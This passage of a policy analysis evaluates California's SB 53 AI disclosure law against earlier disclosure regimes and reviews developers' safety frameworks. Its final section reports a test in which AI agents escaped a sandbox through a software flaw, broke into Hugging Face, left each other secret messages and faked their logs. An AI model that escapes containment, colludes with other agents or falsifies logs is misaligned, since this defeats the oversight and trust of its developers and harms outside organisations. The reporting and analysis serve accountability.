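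In *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, Bui (2005) found a flaw in the share-price studies. All the companies' figures came out on the same day, so any other news that day could move many of the shares together. In 1990, for instance, publication coincided with a price increase by the oil exporters' cartel OPEC, and oil companies' shares did better than expected.

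Bui's data show how much this could matter. On the first publication day, the shares of about 50 oil companies in the inventory did an average of 0.7% worse than expected, with a standard error of 0.3%. That standard error assumes the shares moved independently. If the unexplained movements of any two companies' shares had a correlation of only 0.1, the variance of the average would be 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9 times as large, and the standard error would grow to about 0.7%, as big as the effect itself. When Bui corrected for the shared date, the reaction was no longer statistically significant, and companies in the inventory did no worse than oil companies outside it. Her result weakens Hamilton's finding but doesn't overturn it, because it covers only one industry.

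### Why reported releases fell

Bui also found that much of the reduction in refinery pollution was a by-product of ordinary regulation. Refineries in areas that breached federal air-quality standards faced stricter rules on pollutants such as sulphur dioxide. They also released less toxic waste for their size, a difference equal to about 30% of the average.

By 2004, some 35 states had added their own right-to-know laws. Refineries in states that only required more reporting, or helped companies with it, were no cleaner than those in states that relied on the federal inventory alone. In states that set a numerical target for reducing toxic releases, refineries became much cleaner after the target took effect. Bui concluded that the inventory most probably worked by giving state and local governments data they used to regulate more strictly.

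If she is right, the TRI supports the evidence argument for SB 53 better than it supports the reputation argument. It also suggests that disclosure achieves little until someone uses the disclosed information to make a rule.

### Whether the fall was real

Nobody tracked toxic releases nationally before the law, so researchers have no earlier trend for comparison. In a paper in EPA's workshop volume *Corporate Environmental Behavior and the Effectiveness of Government Interventions* (2004), Kraft, Abel and Stephan point out that many companies estimate their releases, using different methods. A company could therefore report a reduction just by changing its method.

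Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared companies' reported emissions with readings from EPA pollution monitors. The monitors did not always show the large drops that companies reported. Marchi and Hamilton also tested the reported figures against Benford's law, under which about 30% of the numbers in many naturally varying datasets begin with a 1 and fewer than 5% with a 9. The figures for lead and nitric acid did not fit this pattern, which suggests inaccurate estimates. Zahren, Iverson and colleagues (2014), in *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved*, found that the lead figures later became more accurate.

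The reporting thresholds also distorted the data. If the threshold is 10,000 pounds a year and a plant cuts its use of a chemical from 10,100 pounds to 9,900, its releases disappear from the inventory although they have barely changed. Bennear (2008), in *What do we really know?*, estimated that such non-reporting may account for up to 40% of the decline in reported releases in Massachusetts. She also found that ignoring the thresholds could put up to 45% of plants in the wrong group when sorting them into four groups from cleanest to dirtiest.

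Even accurate figures could mislead, because for years the public saw only how many pounds of chemicals were released. A plant that released 1,000 pounds less of a mild chemical and 10 pounds more of a very poisonous one would have looked cleaner. In *Information Disclosure Policy*, Bae, Wilcoxen and Popp compared what states did with the data. Where states passed on the raw figures, total pounds fell but health risks hardly changed. Where they analysed the data and published reports on it, health risks fell significantly. Companies apparently responded to the number people were watching.

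The strongest evidence that openness can reduce pollution comes from a randomised experiment that began in China in 2015. In *Transparency by Chinese cities reduces pollution violations and improves air quality*, Liu, Buntaine and colleagues (2025) found that greater transparency by city governments had both effects. But the disclosures came from governments, which also manage air pollution, so we can learn less from the experiment about companies that report on themselves.

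### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

For more than a decade, the restaurant grading law in Los Angeles seemed to be the clearest success for mandated disclosure. In November 1997 a local television station aired hidden-camera footage of filthy kitchens. A month later the county voted to make restaurants post their hygiene inspection results in the window, as a letter grade on a standard card. Inspectors had scored restaurants for years, but customers had not seen the results at the door.

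Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, compared restaurants in Los Angeles County before and after hygiene grade cards were introduced in January 1998. They estimated that the cards raised inspection scores by about 5%. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not respond to its hygiene score, but afterward a restaurant with an A earned 5% more than one with a B. Hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20% relative to the rest of California. The fall in admissions is the strongest evidence that hygiene improved, because more generous marking by inspectors could have raised scores but would not have reduced admissions.

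Fung, Graham and Weil made restaurant grading their model of good disclosure, and even Ben-Shahar and Schneider once called it an effective "emblem of simplification". Nearly 30 jurisdictions worldwide adopted grades. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) reports that officials or commentators cited the illness finding in 61% of the adoption debates it identified.

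Ho and colleagues were the first to re-examine the finding that restaurant hygiene grades reduced foodborne illness in Los Angeles, and it did not hold up. One of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had struck Southern California a few years before the grades. Hospital admissions in Los Angeles peaked in 1994 and were already falling when the county introduced grades, but the original data began in 1995. Los Angeles would therefore have improved faster than the rest of the state even without grades. Ho and colleagues applied the original method to the other Southern California counties, which had not changed their grading, and found almost the same apparent effect there.

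In their reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) stood by their conclusion. The decline was still pronounced compared with central and northern California, but they agreed that it was insignificant compared with the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the Los Angeles rule might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. That is possible, but it can't explain the part of the decline that came before the grades.

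Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the effects on scores and revenue, so there is still evidence that customers noticed the cards. But without the hospital figures, the higher scores may partly reflect lenient marking. Ho's *Fudging the Nudge* (2012), which studied more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions, gives some reason to suspect this. According to the Transparency Policy Project, it found grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring in New York. Bommasani and colleagues list Ho, a careful sceptic of disclosure, among the California working group's senior advisers.

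Presentation also made a difference. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports an experiment with the review site Yelp and the city of San Francisco in which showing hygiene scores online reduced customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12%, compared with higher-scoring ones. A prominent warning on the worst restaurants reduced those intentions by a further 9% and made the restaurants less likely to receive a second warning.

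### Risk warnings in company reports

SB 53's documents look more like the "risk factors" section of a US company's annual report than like a restaurant grade, which is a single letter from a government inspector. In the risk factors section, a company describes in its own words what could go wrong with its business. The Securities and Exchange Commission has required the section from most listed companies since 2005, but it doesn't prescribe a way to measure the risks.

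In a 2014 paper in the *Review of Accounting Studies*, John Campbell and four co-authors found that companies facing more risk wrote more about it in the risk sections of their filings, and that investors adjusted their view of a company's risk accordingly. Ole-Kristian Hope, Danqi Hu and Hai Lu found in 2016 that share prices reacted more strongly to sections with more specific details, such as names, places, dates and amounts.

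However, the text got worse over time. Travis Dyer, Mark Lang and Lorien Stice-Lawrence studied annual reports from 1996 to 2013 and found that the median length had roughly doubled, to nearly 50,000 words. Rules on three subjects, including risk factors, explained almost all of the growth. Boilerplate and repetition increased, and the reports became less specific. In 2019 Anne Beatty, Lin Cheng and Haiwen Zhang found that investors reacted less to disclosed risk factors after the 2008 financial crisis than before it. All these studies compare companies and years that differ in many ways, so they can't establish what investors would have known without the rule.

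Fear of lawsuits explains part of the growth. US securities law protects some forecasts if the company attached meaningful warnings to them, so lawyers add warnings about as many risks as they can. Shen and colleagues describe a similar response in the food industry, where a duty to declare sesame led more companies to list it as an ingredient, since over-reporting was unlikely to bring a penalty. SB 53 gives companies an incentive to promise too little rather than warn too much, but standard wording is the safe choice in both cases. Boilerplate spread even though investors have money at stake and analysts to read disclosures for them, and readers of AI safety reports are unlikely to be better placed to stop it.

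### Hiring software in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 avoids that weakness by specifying what to measure. Employers that use certain software to screen applicants must have an independent auditor examine it every year. They must then post figures comparing how often it selects people of each sex and racial group. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audits and 13 of the required notices to applicants. The law covers only software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. A missing audit may therefore mean that an employer has no such software, that it considers its software exempt, or that it is breaking the law. The investigators could not tell which, so their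 figures do not give a rate of compliance. Applicants cannot tell either, so they cannot treat a missing audit as a bad sign.

Enforcement did little to help. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller's auditors reported on 32 companies that the city's agency had reviewed. The agency had found one case of non-compliance among them, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases.

SB 53 makes this escape harder because coverage depends on computing power and revenue. But developers still have to judge whether they have modified a model "substantially" enough to require a new transparency report.

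### Europe's large online platforms

The closest parallel to SB 53 is the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires companies to assess the dangers of their own products. Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must examine their "systemic risks" every year, including the spread of illegal content and harm to elections or to children. They must also reduce those risks, pay for an independent audit, and publish both the assessment and the audit. The European Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

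Platforms published their first DSA risk assessments in November 2024. A coalition of civil society groups reviewed them in March 2025 in *Civil Society Responds to DSA Risk Assessment Reports*, published by CDT's European office. The groups objected that the platforms wrote mostly about what users post and much less about risks from their own design, such as how they recommend content. The platforms described many safeguards but gave little data on whether these worked. The reviewers favored strict enforcement, and they examined only the documents, so they could not tell whether users had become safer. Still, the assessments had the weaknesses that critics of SB 53 predict, even though these companies faced audits and far larger fines than SB 53 allows.

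The European Commission issued its first fine under the Digital Services Act in December 2025, when it fined X €120 million over its paid verification badges, its advertisement archive and researchers' access to its data. Outsiders could examine all three for themselves. The fine was not for a poor risk assessment, and a regulator will find it harder to prove that a company has thought too little about a risk.

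### The conditions for success, and SB 53

Four conditions help explain these results: a common measure, disclosures that readers can compare, an audience able to act on them, and some check on their accuracy.

| Law | Common measure | Comparable | Audience able to act | Check on accuracy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxics Release Inventory | Pounds released | Partly | State regulators, perhaps investors | Weak | Reported releases fell, partly for other reasons |
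| Los Angeles restaurant grades | Inspection score | Yes | Diners | Inspectors do the measuring | Customers responded; health benefit unproven |
| Company risk factors | None | Poorly | Investors | Mainly lawsuits | Useful at first, then more boilerplate |
| Local Law 144 | Selection rates | Yes, where posted | Few applicants | Auditors, but weak enforcement | Very few audits posted |
| Digital Services Act | None | Poorly | The Commission and researchers | Annual audits | Long reports with little data on results |

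Five cases can't prove that these conditions cause success, and the laws differ in many other ways. The conditions don't guarantee success either. Ho and colleagues cite David Dranove and co-authors' 2003 study of report cards on heart surgery, which gave patients comparable figures on an outcome they cared about. The report cards left society worse off because of how hospitals then selected patients, since a hospital can improve its death rate by avoiding the sickest ones. An AI developer could similarly improve its reported results by avoiding its most revealing tests.

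Nutrition labels can be inaccurate despite precise reporting rules if checking is weak. US food companies have to report exact quantities in a standard format, but when the Food and Drug Administration sampled products in 1994, it found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content, according to Shen and colleagues. The agency later stopped random sampling and won only two court injunctions over misleading labels between 1998 and 2008.

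SB 53 requires every large developer to cover the same list of topics, but it sets no common measure. Readers can therefore compare two companies' accounts of their thresholds or security, but not their test results. In this respect it resembles company risk-factor disclosures and the Digital Services Act, both of which had disappointing results.

SB 53 does better on audience, though mainly because officials and specialists can use the disclosures, not because customers can. It also has a practical advantage over most of these laws, which is that there is less to read. Only a handful of developers are large enough to owe a full frontier AI framework, so a few capable people could read everything they publish. By contrast, thousands of companies file annual reports, and food labels make hundreds of thousands of claims. The TRI studies suggest that the effect of disclosure depends heavily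 on whether anyone analyses the documents and then regulates, and SB 53 gives no official the job of analysing the published ones.

Checking is even weaker under SB 53, which has neither inspectors like those in Los Angeles nor auditors like those in Europe. The law does penalise false statements, but food makers also faced penalties for false labels, and their products were much easier to test.

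### Why rare disasters are harder

All these comparisons favour disclosure in one respect, because the harms they concern happen often enough to count. Even then, counting can fail to show whether disclosure worked. Ho and colleagues analysed the Los Angeles data because they were designing a randomised trial of restaurant grades for Seattle and the surrounding county. They found that even a 20% fall in hospital admissions would be hard to detect, since a few outbreaks cause most admissions.

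AI catastrophes should be much rarer than food poisoning. Suppose that one would happen every 20 years on average without an effective law, and that an effective law would halve the rate. The chance of getting through a decade with no catastrophe is then about 61% without an effective law and 78% with one. Someone who initially gave the law a 50% chance of being effective should raise that to only 56% after such a decade. It would therefore take a very long time to learn from the absence of disasters whether SB 53 works.

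The Bhopal disaster prompted the TRI, which avoided this problem by having plants report the routine releases that occur every year. Researchers can study those releases, although a fall in them is weak evidence that another Bhopal has become less likely. The AI equivalent would be frequent events, such as failed safety tests, blocked attempts at misuse and near misses. SB 53 will collect few reports of such events, because three of its four kinds of critical safety incident require that harm has already occurred.

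## What have developers published under SB 53?

By June 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI had all published safety frameworks, so readers can now check the prediction that such documents would become boilerplate. The prediction is more accurate for the companies' promises than for their findings. OpenAI, for example, has published the specific finding that one of its models reached the most dangerous level of hacking ability the company recognises. But the companies are vaguest about how much danger would stop a release and who would stop it.

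### The frameworks and their voluntary counterparts

On 19 December 2025, Anthropic became the first major AI company to explain how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Its Frontier Compliance Framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI models and loss of control over them, and uses tiers to evaluate how capable a model is in each area. xAI (2025) dated its framework 30 December. On 17 April 2026, Google DeepMind released version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which it had first published in 2024.

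OpenAI already had a Preparedness Framework, last revised in April 2025. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how its practices match "emerging legal requirements". The *Frontier Governance Framework* states that it is the company's designated framework under SB 53. It also serves as the public summary required by the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

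OpenAI says it keeps both documents because it wants to use the older one, the Preparedness Framework, to advance the science of managing severe risks and to go beyond legal requirements where it sees fit. The Preparedness Framework may also define catastrophic risk differently, and it does not depend on a legal computing threshold.

Anthropic had made the same division five months earlier, and both companies have left readers unsure which promises the state can enforce. For example, OpenAI's new framework refers readers to an appendix of the old one for further detail on how the company decides to release a model. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe that process in its frontier AI framework, but lawyers could disagree about whether the reference makes the appendix binding.

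### When is a model too good at hacking?

All five companies list cyberattacks among the dangers they watch for, so they can fairly be compared on this risk. OpenAI defines three tiers of hacking ability. A model reaches the highest tier if, using software tools, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". It also reaches that tier if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

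Google has one critical level for cyber, which a model reaches by giving "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". "Uplift" is the industry's word for the help a model gives an attacker beyond what other tools provide.

OpenAI's definition is much more specific, although neither contains a number and OpenAI calls its tiers "measurable thresholds". Two security experts who had tested the same model could usefully debate whether it finds unknown flaws in well-defended systems on its own, but they would struggle to settle whether its help is "sufficient", because that depends on how many attackers would use it and how much damage they would do.

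xAI set no cyber threshold at all in its December framework. It wrote that, according to independent assessments, its models remained less capable than a human professional at realistic attacks. It therefore relied on its "basic refusal policy", which means training and instructing its models to decline requests that show clear criminal intent.

| | OpenAI (May 2026) | Google DeepMind (April 2026) | xAI (December 2025) |
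|---|---|---|---|
| Most dangerous cyber level | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems by itself, or carries out novel attacks | "Sufficient uplift" to raise expected harm at severe scale | None |
| What follows | No release unless safeguards bring the remaining risk to "acceptable levels" | A written safety case, a review, and a recommended level of security or another that Google judges adequate | Reassessment with future releases |
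| Who decides | The Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, makes recommendations | "The appropriate governance function" | Unnamed "risk owners" manage the risks |
| What an outsider can check | Roughly, whether a released model has the ability | Very little | Whether the model refuses obvious requests |

Even where an outsider could test the ability, OpenAI's promise is about the risk left after safeguards. It will hold back a model if it judges that risk too high. It runs tests with score thresholds set in advance, but treats the results as one input to a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". The framework does not list the safeguards that each tier would trigger.

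Google also sets "alert thresholds", which are meant to give warning before a model reaches the critical level. When a model crosses one, staff assess how close it is to the critical level and plan a response. If they find it is still far away, the response may include moving the threshold. This can be sensible, because a test may turn out to be too easy, but readers outside the company can't tell whether Google moved a threshold for a good reason or for convenience.

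The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, had experts grade the companies for its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The reviewers advised Anthropic to replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones, and asked OpenAI, Google and Meta to make theirs measurable. *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), a comparison the institute made before the law took effect, noted that Meta gave examples of safeguards, such as filtering and staged release, but prescribed no fixed set.

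The companies can fairly argue that nobody knows how to convert a test score into a probability of disaster. Google admits that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis". That difficulty explains why a company might avoid a numerical threshold, but not why Google does not name the body that can block a release, since naming it requires no science. The institute's reviewers could not work out which body can halt a deployment independently of Google's executives.

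### Safeguards measured against a rival's

When Google judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may consider other companies' models. Google reasons that releasing its own model adds little danger if a rival's equally capable model is already public and poorly protected. It applies similar reasoning to the security of model weights.

The logic is correct for a single company but dangerous if every company follows it. Suppose an attacker needs help from any one of five equally capable models, and each model's safeguards independently fail half the time. The attacker's chance of success is then 1 − 0.5^5, or about 97%. If one company strengthens its safeguards so that they fail only 5% of the time, that chance falls to about 94%, which hardly seems worth the effort. If all five companies do so, it falls to about 23%.

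Google acknowledges the problem, writing that its protections will reduce risk for society only if all relevant organisations provide similar ones. Publishing the clause has some value for policymakers because it shows that a leading developer's standard of safety may depend on its least careful competitor. That would have been hard to learn from a company that kept its framework private.

### Numbers that promise little

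xAI does use numbers for other dangers, and they show that a measurable promise can still be undemanding. Its models must answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted questions on an internal test about biology and chemistry. They must also be dishonest in fewer than 1 in 2 cases on MASK, a public test that compares what a model states under pressure with what it states when asked neutrally.

Suppose a model answers each dangerous question with a probability of 5%, independently of the others. Someone who asks 14 such questions has about an even chance of getting at least one answer, and someone who asks 45 has about a 90% chance. A filter that blocks one version of a question will often block the next, so a real attacker would probably succeed less often. xAI can also revoke accounts, but the limit alone does not keep a patient person from getting help.

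Outsiders can't check the biology figure, because xAI developed the questions with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, for internal use. The honesty test and the model are both public, so the honesty figure is the easiest of xAI's promises to verify. It is also the weakest, since a model could lie in 49% of cases and still pass.

Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute wrote that xAI has no procedure connecting a breached threshold to a decision about release, and that this makes the thresholds "effectively non-binding". That judgment may be slightly too harsh, since xAI describes both thresholds as its "risk acceptance criteria for system deployment". But xAI also writes that the expected benefits of a release may sometimes outweigh the risks a particular test identifies.

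Other parts of the framework are more informative. xAI lists the stages of making a biological or chemical weapon at which it blocks help, such as getting around controls on restricted supplies. It credits SecureBio, RAND and two other organisations with helping to identify these stages. A specialist could dispute the list or suggest additions, as supporters of disclosure hope.

The document also contains the kind of text that critics expected. A stray footnote and what looks like a page number interrupt a sentence about a biology test, apparently because the text was pasted from an older document. The file ends with the training data summary required by California's AB 2013, a law xAI is challenging in court. In the summary, xAI states that it collected its datasets "at various times since xAI was founded", and it prints the same description of its data sources twice.

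### What companies report about particular models

Companies disclose more when they describe a finished model than when they promise what they will do with future ones. On 7 August, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical hacking ability in Astra, an unreleased model, a conclusion it had reached the night before. By 1 September, it believed Astra had this ability, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

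OpenAI released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra was the company's first model at the Critical level and that OpenAI had significantly strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions. OpenAI has since added to the model's online documentation, with a dated note for each change. The additions include a 29 September appendix on a new line of agents that run on Astra.

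This information is timely, specific and alarming, but SB 53 is only partly responsible for its disclosure. The law required a report when OpenAI released the model, but it did not require a warning four weeks earlier. Also, the Critical level comes from the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI does not designate as its framework under SB 53.

Admitting to a dangerous ability may also harm a company less than critics of disclosure assume. A model that finds flaws in well-protected systems is valuable to the people who defend those systems, and in the same text OpenAI introduced Astra as the most capable model it had ever broadly deployed. Weak safeguards and failed safety work do not appeal to customers, so disclosing them would be a harder test of a company's candour.

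Google has made a milder disclosure of the same kind. According to ConductAtlas, a website that analyses companies' published terms, the model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro reports that the model reached Google's alert threshold for cyber but not the critical level. Readers learn that the model is getting closer to the critical level, but they can't tell how close, because Google's framework gives no figure for the gap between the two.

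The law has a clearer effect on timing. Google released a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 without a system card, and Fortune (2025) reported that British lawmakers accused the company of a breach of trust over the delay. Google said it was keeping its public commitments and that Britain's AI Security Institute and other outsiders had tested the model. It had said a fuller report would follow with the final version. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish its report by the day it releases a new frontier model, so it can no longer choose to delay the report until later.

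Companies remain free to decide how much to involve outsiders. OpenAI's framework says that it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts". xAI cites independent assessments of its models' hacking ability without naming who made them. In practice OpenAI does more than its framework promises, as a cautious company would. The Future of Life Institute ranked it first for risk assessment, partly because it works with a wide range of outside testers.

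xAI also writes that it may redact what it publishes to protect public safety, national security and its intellectual property, and that it may show the full text to vetted testers or government agencies. SB 53 allows redactions on similar grounds.

The published documents did not give the institute enough information to grade the companies, so it also sent them a questionnaire. It included six questions about outside testing before release and three about how companies use their models internally, even though SB 53 requires frameworks to cover both subjects. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta replied, but xAI did not.

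### How outside graders score the companies

The average score in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which covers much more than safety, rose from 37 out of 100 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to about 40 in December 2025. Both the companies and the questions changed, so part of the fall may come from a harder test. The decline came before SB 53 took effect, so it isn't evidence of whether the law works, but it does suggest that voluntary openness was not growing steadily.

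The AI Safety Index has editions from before and after the law took effect. For the summer 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June. The table shows the five American companies' grades.

| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Safety frameworks | Risk assessment | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | C+ | B+ |
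| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | C+ | B- |
| Meta | D | D+ | C- | D+ | D+ |
| xAI | D | F | D | D- | D |

One company's overall grade rose, two fell and two stayed the same, which does not look like a race to the top. But the overall grades cover much that SB 53 does not. The institute also added two indicators, on major safety incidents and military use, to the 35 it kept from the winter edition. OpenAI's lower grade could therefore reflect the new indicators or its conduct in other areas rather than worse disclosures.

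The grades also depend on the experts' judgement, because each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute published only the averages, so readers can't see how far the experts disagreed. Several of them want stricter regulation, and a panel drawn from industry might have given higher grades. David Krueger co-wrote *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, and Sneha Revanur leads Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation.

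The reviewers could still tell the five companies' safety frameworks apart, grading them from B- to D, which would have been difficult if every company had used the same empty wording. They gave Meta credit for describing its risks and threats in more detail than before. Overall, they found that the companies had published fuller frameworks with "weak teeth", which sometimes lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits or clear authority to make decisions.

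### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

Within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking it. The complaint concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model OpenAI released in early February 2026. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was the first model to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

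According to the Midas Project, that level required OpenAI to add safeguards against misalignment, meaning measures to stop the model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have added them before the release.

OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It read the framework as requiring the safeguards only if a model combines high cyber ability with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods, and it believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked such autonomy. The company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report it published with the model.

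Nathan Calvin, vice-president and general counsel of Encode, answered that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project said OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. It added that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

OpenAI's interpretation has some logic, since a model that can't act alone for long has less opportunity to do damage by itself. The company's evidence is weaker. It acknowledged that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, so it relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement. Even if everyone accepted OpenAI's reading of the rule, no outsider could confirm that the company had followed it.

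The episode supports both sides of the argument about disclosure. A small group compared two public documents, spotted an apparent contradiction and got OpenAI to respond publicly. It could do so only because the Preparedness Framework was fairly specific. But OpenAI defended itself by pointing to the ambiguity of its own text, and a company that can use that defense has little reason to write more clearly.

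Critics would find it harder to show that OpenAI had violated the framework it published in May. The framework has separate tiers for hacking and for loss of control, and it contains no rule that a high cyber tier requires safeguards against misalignment. In the same dispute under that text alone, the Midas Project would have to show that the remaining risk exceeded "acceptable levels", a standard that OpenAI applies itself. The new document also had to satisfy European rules, so the complaint may not be the reason for its wording. But critics of SB 53 would predict this sequence, in which a specific promise led to an accusation and a more general promise followed.

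The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI transparency and safety laws but could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Such confidentiality is normal for a prosecutor, but it left other developers without guidance from the state on whether a company may resolve an ambiguity in its own favour after the event. Americans for Responsible Innovation had warned that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, and in this case a watchdog had to compare the documents.

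Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets". If he is right about the facts, OpenAI failed to meet a standard it had written for itself.

Attorneys general in other states cannot sue under SB 53, so they have to rely on other laws or on public pressure. In August 2026, 15 of them demanded information from OpenAI about an agent that had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. In a letter to the company, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) objected that OpenAI had failed to confirm that the environment was isolated.

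### What the law itself has changed

Most of what these companies publish predates the mandate. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, proposed safety policies of this kind in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted 12 developers that had published them by December 2025, including all five companies compared here. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the modest bills that became law "mirror industrial practice". Because legislators copied what the companies were already doing, a resemblance between the law and the companies' conduct is poor evidence that the law caused that conduct.

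xAI's case shows how little a company may have had to change. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute described the safeguards in its existing policy as safety training, system prompts (standing instructions to the model) and filters on what goes in and comes out. The framework that xAI published a month later to comply with SB 53 lists the same measures against malicious use.

Other changes are larger. OpenAI and Anthropic wrote new documents, and Meta added detail on how it identifies risks. Google added a lower set of warning levels for weapons of mass destruction and for models that might undermine human control, though not for cyber risks. The Future of Life Institute observes that the companies revised their frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. This timing suggests that legal requirements contributed to the revisions, but it doesn't show which law did.

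Over the same period, according to the institute's report, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development on their own if their models approached a red line. Some of the companies now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. The reviewers complained that the companies were shifting their standards.

The institute dates Anthropic's retreat to version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. METR's *Published company policies* dates that version to February 2026, a month after SB 53 took effect. Anthropic had published four versions of the policy between September 2023 and May 2025, and it has published five since February. Two months before the change, it had praised SB 53 for ensuring that commitments "can't be abandoned quietly". The change was visible, since the old and new versions are both public and experts marked the company down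 for the difference. But the pledge was in Anthropic's voluntary policy, not in the framework that the law requires it to follow. Even if the pledge had been in that framework, SB 53 would have allowed the change as long as Anthropic published its reasons.

Companies might have published less by now without the law, though nobody can observe that alternative. The fall in transparency scores before 2026 makes this plausible, as does the competition that Anthropic warned about when it endorsed the bill. On this view, SB 53 has kept developers from withdrawing documents as their models became more dangerous, but it has not made the documents much better. The state could still ask for more, since how much detail a framework must contain was still an open implementation question in November 2026, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*.

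OpenAI's framework offers some evidence on what might make these documents better, because it covers both California's rules and the EU's. For models covered by the EU's AI Act, OpenAI promises to update its report on a model, as appropriate, if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risks has been materially undermined. Under the EU's code of practice, it will also write and carry out a remediation plan if it finds that it has not followed its framework. It makes neither promise for California. These are commitments about procedure, and a single document can't establish a pattern, but OpenAI did commit to more, at the same time and for the same models, where the rules called for more.

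## Has the disclosed information reached and changed policy?

In the summer of 2026 the public learned that AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had entered the systems of outside organisations during tests, and within months California's governor was proposing much stricter rules. This evidence changed policy, but SB 53 had not required anyone to disclose it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

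The best-documented incident began as an internal OpenAI test of how well its models could hack. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the company had switched off the safety filters that normally block cyberattacks. It kept the models in a "sandbox", an isolated environment whose only link to the outside was a service that fetched software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine inside OpenAI's network until they reached one with internet access. They reasoned that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, might be storing the answers to the test, and used stolen credentials and other methods to break in.

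Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that about 1,200 AI agents (models acting by themselves over many steps) found a message board where agents were leaving each other secret messages, and that 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Outside investigators found that the agents had also faked parts of their activity logs. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion on its own and announced it on 16 July, before OpenAI told the public that its models were responsible.

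### Why SB 53 did not require a report

On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told an Assembly hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report to the state. The law's list of four kinds of critical safety incident largely explains why.

| Kind of incident | How the attack compares |
|---|---|
| Theft or alteration of a model's weights, or unauthorised access to them, that leads to death or injury | No known death or injury |
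| Harm from a catastrophic risk | The law's list includes cyberattacks without human oversight, but there is no sign of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of $1 billion in damage |
| Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but there was no known death or injury |
| A model deceiving its developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Open to argument |

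The law's exclusion covers only tests designed to provoke the deception. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, and nobody had told the models to leave the sandbox. If faking logs counts as deceiving OpenAI, the exclusion may not apply, and the remaining question is whether the deception showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Reasonable people could disagree about that, and the developer decides first. The investigators' report came out in late August, after Snow had testified.

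The definition also fits poorly with the legislature's stated purpose. According to the findings, as AGORA reproduces them, legislators wanted incident reports to alert the authorities to "ongoing and emerging risks", but most of the definition covers only harm that has already happened.

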